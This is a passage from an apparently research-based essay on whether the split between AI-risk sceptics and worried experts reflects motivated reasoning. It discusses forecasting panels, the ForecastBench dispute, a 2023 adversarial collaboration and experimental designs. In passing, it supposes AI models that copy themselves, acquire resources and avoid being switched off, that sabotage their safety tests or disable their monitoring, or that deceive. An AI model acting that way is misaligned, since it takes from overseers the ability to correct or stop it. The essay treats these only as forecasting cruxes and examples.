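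AI forecasting systems make these misses too, which counts strongly against identity as the main reason for them. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The AI systems learned from human writing, so they may have absorbed human habits, but they have no title as forecasters to protect. Starting from past rates of change seems to be enough to produce the error.

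### How far each group has moved

If superforecasters were protecting a low view of AI, they should have resisted revising it. The LEAP panel allowed a test in April and May 2026, when its eighth set of questions repeated one from nine months earlier. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages:

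| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as the experts did, and the gap between the groups halved. The changes were modest, though, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

The panel had no earlier dates for AGI to compare with, but the 2022 tournament gives a rough starting point. According to Hadshar, superforecasters then gave a 20.5% chance that AGI would exist by 2050, and the few experts who answered gave 46%. In 2026 both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, superforecasters' median date is 2047 and experts' is 2050, so each group gives about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by its median date. By this crude calculation, superforecasters have doubled their estimate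 and experts have hardly changed theirs. The definitions of AGI and the people surveyed both differ, so the numbers support only the general conclusion that superforecasters have moved most of the way to the experts' view of when AGI will arrive.

Other surveys had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups made similar forecasts on most questions about AI research, though their reasons differed deeply. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how far AI might speed up its own development. Once both groups assumed a particular test result, their estimates were within three percentage points of each other.

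This is good evidence that superforecasters follow their own ethos when they get feedback from events, but weaker evidence about how they judge extinction risk. Good forecasters are supposed to raise a forecast after AI progress exceeds it, so an increase confirms their identity rather than threatening it. Accepting a high risk of extinction, however, would mean trusting a causal argument about something that has never happened. Sempere (2023), himself a forecaster, wrote in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions, so at least some members of the community can openly acknowledge the limits of their method.

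### A challenge to the superforecasters' own standing

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued that AI was close to matching the best human forecasters. On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* went further. ForecastBench is the institute's own test, which compares AI forecasts with ones superforecasters made in 2024. Eight days later, Good Judgment published a reply. The company owns the trademark on "Superforecaster", so its reputation and revenue were at stake. The institute's motives were less obvious. Tetlock himself is one of its leaders, but a milestone also draws attention to its test.

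ForecastBench converts the Brier score into an index:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, which is 50 on the index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. According to Harford, by October superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8.

The institute's best argument came from questions about events that people were betting on or forecasting on public platforms. These questions often call for judgment about one-off events, where humans ought to have an advantage, yet a system from Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute added that the margins of error overlapped substantially, so the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

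Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* answered that the humans had forecast under different conditions. They had forecast once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and keep revising. Hatch had already pointed out that the people and the newer AI systems answered none of the same questions. This is a strong objection, because the institute compared the two groups using a statistical adjustment that, by its own account, becomes less reliable over time.

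Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. For each of these questions, all forecasters, including the superforecasters, saw a market price that was ten days old by the time their forecasts were due. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting these prices unchanged would score about 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying that price can't explain the system's result. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none of the 527, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the market price.

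The dispute allows a test for unequal scrutiny, because Good Judgment had also written about the benchmark when superforecasters were winning. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* listed most of the same faults, including the old human forecasts, the lack of teams and the copying, but still called the superforecasters' lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions "commanding". Once the lead had gone, the company treated those faults as reasons to set the comparison aside. Its objections were consistent and mostly sound, but it relied on the flawed scores while superforecasters were ahead.

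Good Judgment used another contest in a similar way. Hatch had stressed that the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, are not superforecasters. *Not So Fast* then cited their victories over AI as evidence for the human side. Their lead has since shrunk. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten Metaculus professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment's complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply to this contest, but its point that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters still does.

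A company with a product to sell would behave this way even if none of its forecasters were biased, and the forecasters were more willing than the company to concede. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat their benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Many added that this would mean little because the test favours machines, which made the prediction easier to accept. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier, that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so his incentives had changed as well as the evidence.

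Hatch has said that a fair contest needs the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, with enough questions to matter. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. If AI won under Hatch's conditions and Good Judgment accepted the result, the company's complaints in July would look like honest criticism of a weak comparison. If Good Judgment instead raised faults it had not mentioned beforehand, it would more likely be protecting the title.

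## What structured exchange between the camps showed

Superforecasters revised their views on AI progress after events proved them wrong. Nobody can wait for events to settle a dispute about extinction, so people who want the camps to agree have mostly hoped that argument would persuade them. The first large attempt was the 2022 tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that it failed to produce agreement, even though participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers thought the test was unfair because they suspected that participants had barely engaged with one another, or that nobody there could make a good case that the danger was real.

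The 2023 study was partly a response to these complaints. In the full 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find what would settle the matter. Their peer-reviewed article of December 2025 covers two studies, and long-run estimates barely changed in either.

### Who took part

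The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers chose them for giving good reasons for their forecasts and working well with others. The organisers found the eleven worried participants through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search among AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. They wanted people who would put the risk above 10%, though three recruits started at 10% or less.

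This way of recruiting made a stalemate more likely. The sceptics had been through months of argument about AI and still gave low estimates, and the worried participants had been recommended as people who could present their side clearly. Undecided machine-learning researchers might have changed their estimates more.

The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

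### How far they moved

| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate after | 20% | 0.12% |
| People who raised their estimate | 0 | 5 |
| People who lowered it | 6 | 4 |
| People who kept it the same | 5 | 1 |

The eleventh sceptic only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Only the worried group clearly moved in one direction, and more than half of its total fall came from one person, who went from 60% to 30%.

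That person was one of three who said they had become more hopeful about society's response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were paying attention. A second had seen people take the risk more seriously than expected. The third had left regulation out of the original estimate and now included it. The sceptics had kept arguing that society would react to danger, which may have contributed to this last change, but the participant did not mention them.

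A worried researcher protecting their standing would find it easy to accept the news that governments had started to listen. They could lower their estimate without conceding anything to the sceptics, and might even see the news as their own side's success. But the news was real, and a fair-minded person should have responded to it too. The organisers had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so nobody can say how much of the five-point fall the debate caused.

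Another worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without promptly killing everyone. They now gave that outcome 10%, so they were probably about as worried as before.

Some sceptics did respond to argument. One guessed that there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that the forecast must already be too low. This is sound reasoning, since people who expect to be more worried later should be more worried now. The sceptic raised their estimate tenfold, but only from one in a hundred million to one in ten million. Another sceptic, who had cut their estimate earlier, later doubled it because most other people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds.

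Small changes in belief are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Many of those scholars had run new experiments together, whereas the participants in the AI study mostly exchanged arguments.

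### Understanding without agreement

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched fairly well. Worried participants knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without evidence. The sceptics knew that the worried group considered AI hard to control and companies too hasty. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' lists left out the worried group's first point, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

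Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven worried participants were also satisfied with the other group. This makes ignorance or plain hostility a poor explanation for the stalemate. It is weaker evidence about identity-protective cognition, because people can describe an opponent's argument accurately without the risk to their standing that comes with accepting it.

### What would change their minds

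The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate on the main question. They turned the best of these into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if that event happened.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake:

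| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptical) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The expected gap, weighted by how likely the two thought each outcome was, is about 21.5 points, 5% smaller than before. Alarming evidence would widen the gap. It would narrow only if nothing alarming happened, because Yael would then worry a little less.

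A sceptic's low estimate limits how much they can expect it to rise, so expecting so little change need not be a sign of stubbornness. If someone at 0.1% thought there was a 10% chance that their estimate would be 1% by 2030, that possibility alone would account for their whole current estimate (10% × 1% = 0.1%). The median sceptic said that a positive finding by METR would raise their estimate to 1%, ten times its original level. People who only wanted to defend a position would have had little reason to name evidence that could count so heavily against it.

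Members of the same camp often disagreed about what evidence would mean. When the organisers asked about a year of 15% growth in the world economy by 2070, six worried participants said it would make them less worried about extinction and five said it would make them more worried. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was near. Neither camp had a party line on this question. The worried group was more united on some others, and all of its members said they would become less worried if leading safety researchers did.

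### Whose change of mind would count

For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. The sceptics' question was whether the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI among superforecasters from the 2022 tournament would rise from about 0.4% to at least 5%.

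Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer. Let *p* be the person's current estimate of the risk, *q* the chance that the answer is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates they would hold after a yes and a no. The score is

*q* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*)

where *D* measures how far an estimate has moved from *p* to some new value *x*:

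*D*(*x*, *p*) = *x* log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*))

Dividing this by the score of a perfect question, one that reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, gives a percentage. For example, a worried participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30% and saw a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they did not. The formula gives 2.4%, so Riley expected the question to be about a fortieth as informative as a perfect one.

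These are the medians for both peer questions:

| Who changes their mind | Who is answering | Chance of it | Estimate of risk if yes | Estimate if no | Share of a perfect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Worried group | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Safety researchers | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Superforecasters | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters | Worried group | 30% | 28% | 17% | 0.43% |

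The percentages are small, so even the best questions left most of each person's uncertainty unresolved. The ranking is more reliable for the worried group than for the sceptics. When the organisers redrew their samples at random many times, the question about safety researchers nearly always stayed near the top. The superforecaster question ranked above each alternative in only about three-quarters of the sceptics' samples, and the organisers discarded four people's answers to it as inconsistent or implausible, more than for any other question.

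One explanation for why peers matter so much is informational influence, or following people because they probably know something. If three careful researchers whose judgment Riley trusts all become much less worried, they have probably learned something that would persuade Riley too. The other explanation is normative influence, or following people to be accepted. In that case, Riley would find it safe to become less worried once the people whose respect matters had done so. Rosenberg and colleagues think informational influence is more likely but say future work is needed to separate the two.

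Some details favour their view. Worried participants expected that if the researchers halved their estimates, their own median would fall to 6%, about a quarter of where it started. Halving would have been enough to match their peers, so it is as if they took the researchers' change of mind as a sign of very good news. They also expected to respond to superforecasters, whose approval they hardly need. The sceptics' answers are harder to interpret, because they expected to stay about as far below the typical superforecaster as they already were, which would make sense if they shared new information with the group or if they were keeping their place in it.

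The sceptics had a fair reason for their indifference to safety researchers, even though it looks tribal. The question was about researchers becoming less worried, and people who already put the risk at 0.1% have little to learn from others moving in their direction. One sceptic gave more weight to the researchers' reasons than to their allegiance, saying that they thought very differently from him or her and that it would depend on why they had changed their minds.

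These results don't rule out conformity, because participants could report only the influence they were aware of. Someone who followed the group to be accepted might sincerely report following the evidence. Researchers could learn more by showing people the reasons that changed their peers' minds without revealing that their peers had changed them. If the reasons were just as persuasive without that information, conformity would explain little of the effect.

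The question about safety researchers would also tend to push the camps apart. The researchers will most likely not become less worried. If so, people like Riley would become slightly more worried, and most sceptics would not change their views.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The camps were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. These outcomes were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human wellbeing to below 4 on a scale of 10.

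| When one of these first happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

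The sceptics' answers about the year 3023 would be very surprising if being a sceptic meant having to believe that AI is safe. Several sceptics said that they considered even a 1% risk far too high. But identity-protective cognition would also predict agreement about 3023, because people's social groups have no position on that date, and a sharp divide over extinction by 2100, the figure people in this debate quote at one another. The simpler explanation is that the sceptics expect everything to take longer. They made the same assumption about other technologies, so they probably didn't adopt it to win this argument.

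One worried participant pointed out that the groups also combined uncertainties in opposite ways. If four independent things each have a 60% chance of happening, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Sceptics tended to list things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, which would make the risk 13% in this example, while worried participants tended to list things that must all go right for humanity to survive, which would make it 87%. Discussing the individual steps for eight weeks would not settle which list to start from.

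Another reader of the institute's summary asked whether the worried group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI. If the group trusts them only about AI, it might be making an exception for an idea its members are attached to. A third reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. Both points are reasonable, and Rosenberg and colleagues would like to test whether the same people trust such arguments in other debates.

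### One evening at Harvard

An audience at Harvard seemed far easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes how the audience's views changed at an event on 11 March 2026 about Soares's book with Yudkowsky. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, the median estimate of the risk if companies develop AI largely without interference rose from 50% to 70%.

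The rise in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. In odds, it rose by a factor of about 1.3, roughly as large as the worried group's fall from 25% to 20% in the 2023 study. The Harvard audience took only an hour to shift, but they had chosen to hear the case for danger. Most of those who changed their answer moved towards the speaker's view, whereas the worried participants in 2023 had moved towards their opponents' view.

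How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Participants familiar with the topic had not started with noticeably higher estimates, so they did not simply have less room to rise. The fall in the experts' estimates means little because only two of them changed their estimates.

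Prior knowledge would produce this pattern even without bias. If a person's view is the average of *n* equally good sources and the talk adds one more, the talk moves them 1/(*n* + 1) of the way towards the speaker's view. Someone with one earlier source moves halfway, while someone with nineteen moves a twentieth of the way. People who know the arguments may also learn nothing new, because they have already heard most of what the speaker will say.

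Commitment would produce the same pattern, because people who have read a lot about AI risk are more likely to have argued about it in public, made friends through it or taken a job in it, and so have more to lose by changing their minds. To separate the effect of commitment from that of knowledge, researchers would need to study people who know the arguments well but have no stake in them, such as students who took a compulsory course, and people who have a stake but know little, such as new members of a campus group. Kestin and Soares asked the audience about their occupations and familiarity with the subject, but not about their ties to any community.

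### What nobody measured

The 2023 study did not compare what people said publicly with what they would say anonymously. The published report uses aliases, but participants met on video calls during the project and could see how their forecasts compared with others'. If some had privately changed their views more than they admitted, a second, secret forecast might have revealed it. The Harvard poll was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to agree with the speaker, but it had no public version for comparison.

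Neither study measured how strongly people identified with their group. A superforecaster who forecasts as a hobby should find it easier to accept a 5% risk than one who has built a career on the title. The studies also didn't ask participants how they thought their colleagues would react if they changed sides. This may be the most serious omission, because the social pressure against updating comes largely from that expectation. Answering such questions would have needed a larger study, since with eleven people in a group a correlation has to be above about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

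The organisers have a written record of how each participant expected to respond to events before 2030, which they can compare with what people actually do. One mismatch already appeared during the project. Worried participants had often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention.

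## Telling motivated reasoning from different starting beliefs

Researchers have argued for decades about how to tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement, mostly in studies of American politics. Some of their better experiments could be adapted to AI risk.

### How honest and motivated people reach the same answer

Suppose a testing organisation reports that a new AI model sabotaged its own safety tests. Before the report, Emma thought there was a 1% chance that the model would do this. She also thought the organisation was 80% likely to be careful, meaning it would report sabotage if and only if it had happened, and 20% likely to be alarmist, meaning it would report sabotage whatever happened. A report was therefore certain if the model sabotaged the tests and 20% likely if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, so Emma's estimate rises from 1% to 4.8%.

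Emma should also trust the organisation less. Before the report appeared, there was a 20% chance that the organisation was alarmist, and only a 0.8% chance (80% × 1%) that it was careful and had real sabotage to report. Now she should think it about 96% likely to be alarmist. She has no grudge against it, but the news was so surprising that an unreliable source is the more likely explanation.

Felix trusted the organisation as much as Emma did, but he thought there was a 4% chance of sabotage. If he had nothing at stake, he would multiply his odds by 5 and arrive at 17%. But his colleagues laugh at people who take such reports seriously, so he looks for flaws in the report, treats the likelihood ratio as 1.2, and ends up at 4.8%. He and Emma now give the same estimate, and both explain it by calling the organisation alarmist.

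Researchers who had asked for estimates beforehand could tell Emma from Felix, but not Felix from Grace. Grace also started at 4%, and she honestly gave the report a ratio of 1.2 because she had seen the organisation withdraw earlier claims.

| | Estimate before | Likelihood ratio used | Estimate after | Source of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 1% | 5 | 4.8% | The news was very surprising |
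| Felix | 4% | 1.2 | 4.8% | Believing it would embarrass him |
| Grace | 4% | 1.2 | 4.8% | The organisation has a poor record |

Motivated reasoning and different starting beliefs can predict the same data, a problem called observational equivalence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that even knowing someone's estimates before and after they see the evidence is not enough to show bias. Researchers would also have to know how strong the evidence was, which nobody knows for most real-world information.

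Groups can move further apart even when no one is biased. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study suggesting that humans are causing climate change. All six think it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, but two of the Republicans had already taken the study into account, so they rightly don't change their estimates. On Kahan's figures, the Democrats' average rises from 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%. The gap grows from 38 points to 55, although everyone has treated the evidence fairly. Something similar could have happened in the 2023 study, since the sceptics had already spent months on arguments about AI in the 2022 tournament.

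People can also be reasoning honestly when they move in the opposite direction from the evidence. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, discuss an experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the messages raised their support, and three lowered it. People who think a speaker is well informed and wants the opposite of what they want can sensibly treat the speaker's advice as a reason to do the reverse, even though this looks like stubbornness. A machine-learning professor who thinks AI companies talk about extinction to win favourable regulation could likewise become less worried after hearing a chief executive's warning.

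### Why the usual experiments do not separate them

According to *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), most experiments on political bias use one of two designs. In outcome switching, everyone reads about the same methods, but the researchers vary whether the result suits the reader's politics. Mahoney's study of referees and the experiment with the gun-control tables used a similar design. In party-cue experiments, everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it.

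Researchers using either design assign people to versions at random, so the groups start out alike. But a difference between the groups shows the effect of motive only if the treatment changes nothing else relevant, and Tappin and colleagues argue that it often changes other things too. Switching a result also changes how well it fits what readers already believed. Switching an endorsement changes what they can learn from it, since a voter who thinks her party usually backs good policies has a reason to favour one it supports.

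*Bayesian or biased?* (2020), also by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, discusses an experiment in which Kahan asked people to judge a short test of analytical thinking. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when they read that people who accept climate change scored higher on it, and participants on the right did the reverse. Group loyalty may explain this, but so may prior beliefs. A liberal who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics do well. People also reason differently about conclusions they find hard to believe, even on non-political topics.

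People who give evidence a low rating have not always ignored it. In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research lower than other readers did, but they still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Similarly, a superforecaster might harshly criticize a paper on deceptive AI and still double his estimate of the danger.

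Druckman and McGrath see the main obstacle to telling motivated reasoning from different starting beliefs as the fact that people differ in whom they find credible. In one study they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded most groups but not well-informed Republicans, who may have been defending a belief or may have sincerely distrusted climate scientists. A similar study about AI would face the same difficulty. If machine-learning researchers rated a paper lower when it carried the name of Yudkowsky's institute than when it carried a university's, they might be marking down a rival group or relying on what they knew about each institution's work. Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence either way, not that motivated reasoning is rare.

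### Kahan's reply

Kahan accepts much of this criticism but thinks a well-designed experiment can avoid it. He focuses on how a person arrives at the likelihood ratio. In his account, honest reasoners base it on criteria that help them find the truth, people with confirmation bias base it on what they already believe, and people protecting an identity base it on how the conclusion would affect their place in a group. The last two are easy to confuse because group identity usually shaped the existing belief too.

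Kahan's test is to show everyone the same piece of evidence, randomly vary what accepting it would mean for their group, and see whether that changes how much weight they give it. Their overall belief need not change, since someone with a strong prior can read one study fairly and still hold the same view. In his blog post *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, Kahan complains that sceptics attack studies that didn't use this design and ignore the ones that did.

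One of his own experiments shows the advantage. Before evaluating evidence of global warming, some participants read about geoengineering, technological fixes for the climate that might make emission limits unnecessary, and others read about stricter emission limits. Supporters of free markets rated the evidence as much stronger after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits, while opponents rated it as weaker. Confirmation bias does not predict this result, because reading about a remedy should not change anyone's prior belief about whether the planet is warming.

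This answers the objection about prior beliefs well, but Druckman and McGrath's point about credibility less well. Someone who suspects climate scientists of exaggerating to get industry regulated has less reason to suspect them when the remedy is a new technology. That judgement about the source could be sincere. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

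Researchers could show machine-learning specialists the same experimental result on deceptive AI models but vary the introduction. Some would first read that the likely remedy is better engineering by people like them, and others that it is a halt to training large models. A study with about 350 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in how strong the two groups considered the evidence. Researchers should also ask how much participants trust the scientists who produced the evidence. If trust differed between the groups as much as the ratings did, the study's findings would be hard to interpret.

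### Evidence of known strength

Researchers can avoid guessing how strong the evidence is by setting its strength themselves. In *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans estimated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each estimate they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be right two times in three. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who started at 40% and saw TRUE should have ended at 57%. The researchers could therefore measure how far people's answers were from the correct ones and whether the errors favoured their party. They found little evidence that analytical people were more biased, and these people's answers were closer to the correct ones.

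In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) went further and gave people messages from which an honest reasoner would learn nothing. Participants first estimated a number, such as the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, by giving the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. They then read that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. This message came from one of two sources picked at random, True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

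An honest participant thinks "greater" and "less" are equally likely to be right, so either source is equally likely to send either message. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1:

P("greater" if True News) / P("greater" if Fake News) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

This holds whatever her politics. If a Republican believes that murder soared under Obama, her guess already reflects that belief, so she has no honest reason to trust "greater" more than "less".

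Yet the 897 participants who preferred one party rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The bias appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was stronger among strong partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later and confirmed the main results.

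Participants gave welcome messages about a 62% chance of being true and unwelcome ones about 53%. Two opposed partisans who started with the same beliefs and read the same message would end up with odds differing by a factor of about 1.45. If this happened with each new piece of evidence, fourteen pieces would produce a 200-fold difference in odds, roughly the final gap between the two camps in the 2023 study. This is only an illustration, because real pieces of evidence overlap and people can correct themselves between pieces.

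The design has weaknesses. People who made a hasty first guess and then moved towards their party's answer when they thought again would look biased even if they had not misread the message. Thaler found no sign that participants thought longer about welcome messages than unwelcome ones, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The design also cannot distinguish a strong bias from a strong wish for a particular answer. The participants were online workers, 64% of whom preferred the Democrats.

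It also works only for questions with a known numerical answer, so it can't be used for the chance of extinction. Researchers could instead ask safety researchers, machine-learning researchers and superforecasters about a dozen obscure facts for which each camp would prefer a particular answer, such as how often a particular model tried to disable its monitoring in a published test, or how much a training method reduced deception. They would also need neutral questions, such as ones about chip prices. If AI specialists' answers vary about as much as those of Thaler's participants, 100 people from each camp would be enough to detect a bias of 5 points within a camp and a difference of about 7 points between two camps. This may be the most efficient of all the designs, since it needs few people and no assumption about anyone's prior.

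### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with the kind of information people meet in ordinary life. They relied on a simple property of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Two pieces of information should lead an honest person to the same belief whichever comes first, just as numbers give the same product in any order. This is true even if one piece affects how the other should be read, as long as the person ends up with both. A motive can make the order matter. Someone who already knows which conclusion she wants can ignore unwelcome facts as she reads them, while someone who learns which one she wants only after reading would have to forget facts she had already taken in.

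In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show politicians from either party supporting or opposing a proposal. Participants saw these endorsements either before or after they read a reason for or against the proposal. Their support was about 12 percentage points higher when their own party's politicians supported the proposal, but this effect was no larger when the endorsement came first. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data were consistent with an increase of at most about 1 point. People evidently followed their party, but the endorsements do not seem to have made them read the reasons unfairly.

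The second study left out political parties. Another 1,500 people considered three proposals each, and the researchers randomly assigned which side each person would argue, with a bonus for persuasive writing. Everyone read four pieces of information, but some learned their side before reading and some afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing for a proposal ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12 points among those who knew their side from the start. About half of the extra effect seems to have built up while people were reading. They did not remember facts that supported their side significantly better, so they may have given those facts more weight.

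Thaler found political bias and Little and Nunnari's first study did not, perhaps because the topics differed. Thaler asked about crime, race and guns, on which partisans already know what they want to be true. Little and Nunnari needed proposals without a party label, such as ranked-choice voting, which few people strongly identify with. The design would also miss a motive that had already shaped someone's prior but did not affect how they read new information. An order effect can also have causes other than motivated reasoning, since people tend to remember what comes first or last.

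Most specialists in the AI debate have known for years which side they are on, and many of them argue for it as part of their job. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists are more prone to this bias than ordinary voters, and the same may be true of people who write papers, give talks and appear on podcasts about AI risk. The organisers of the 2023 study recruited some participants partly because they could present their side well, so the result may apply more to advocates than to ordinary members of either camp.

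Researchers could test whether arguing has this effect on AI questions by recruiting graduate students in machine learning who have taken no public position. Each student would read four findings on each of three questions, such as whether companies will be able to switch off the most capable models in 2035. The researchers would randomly assign students sides to argue and reveal them either before or after the reading. If answers varied as much as in the original study, a sample of about 900 students would give an 80% chance of detecting an order effect of the same size.

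Established specialists need a different version because they already know which side they are on. Researchers could hide which side the evidence favours. They could describe a technical experiment on how models learn goals, and reveal either before or after the description whether its result makes AI easier or harder to control. A safety researcher who judged the experiment fairly would end with the same estimate whether they learned this before or after. This version might also need several hundred participants, which is a large number for a small field.

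### Paying people to be accurate

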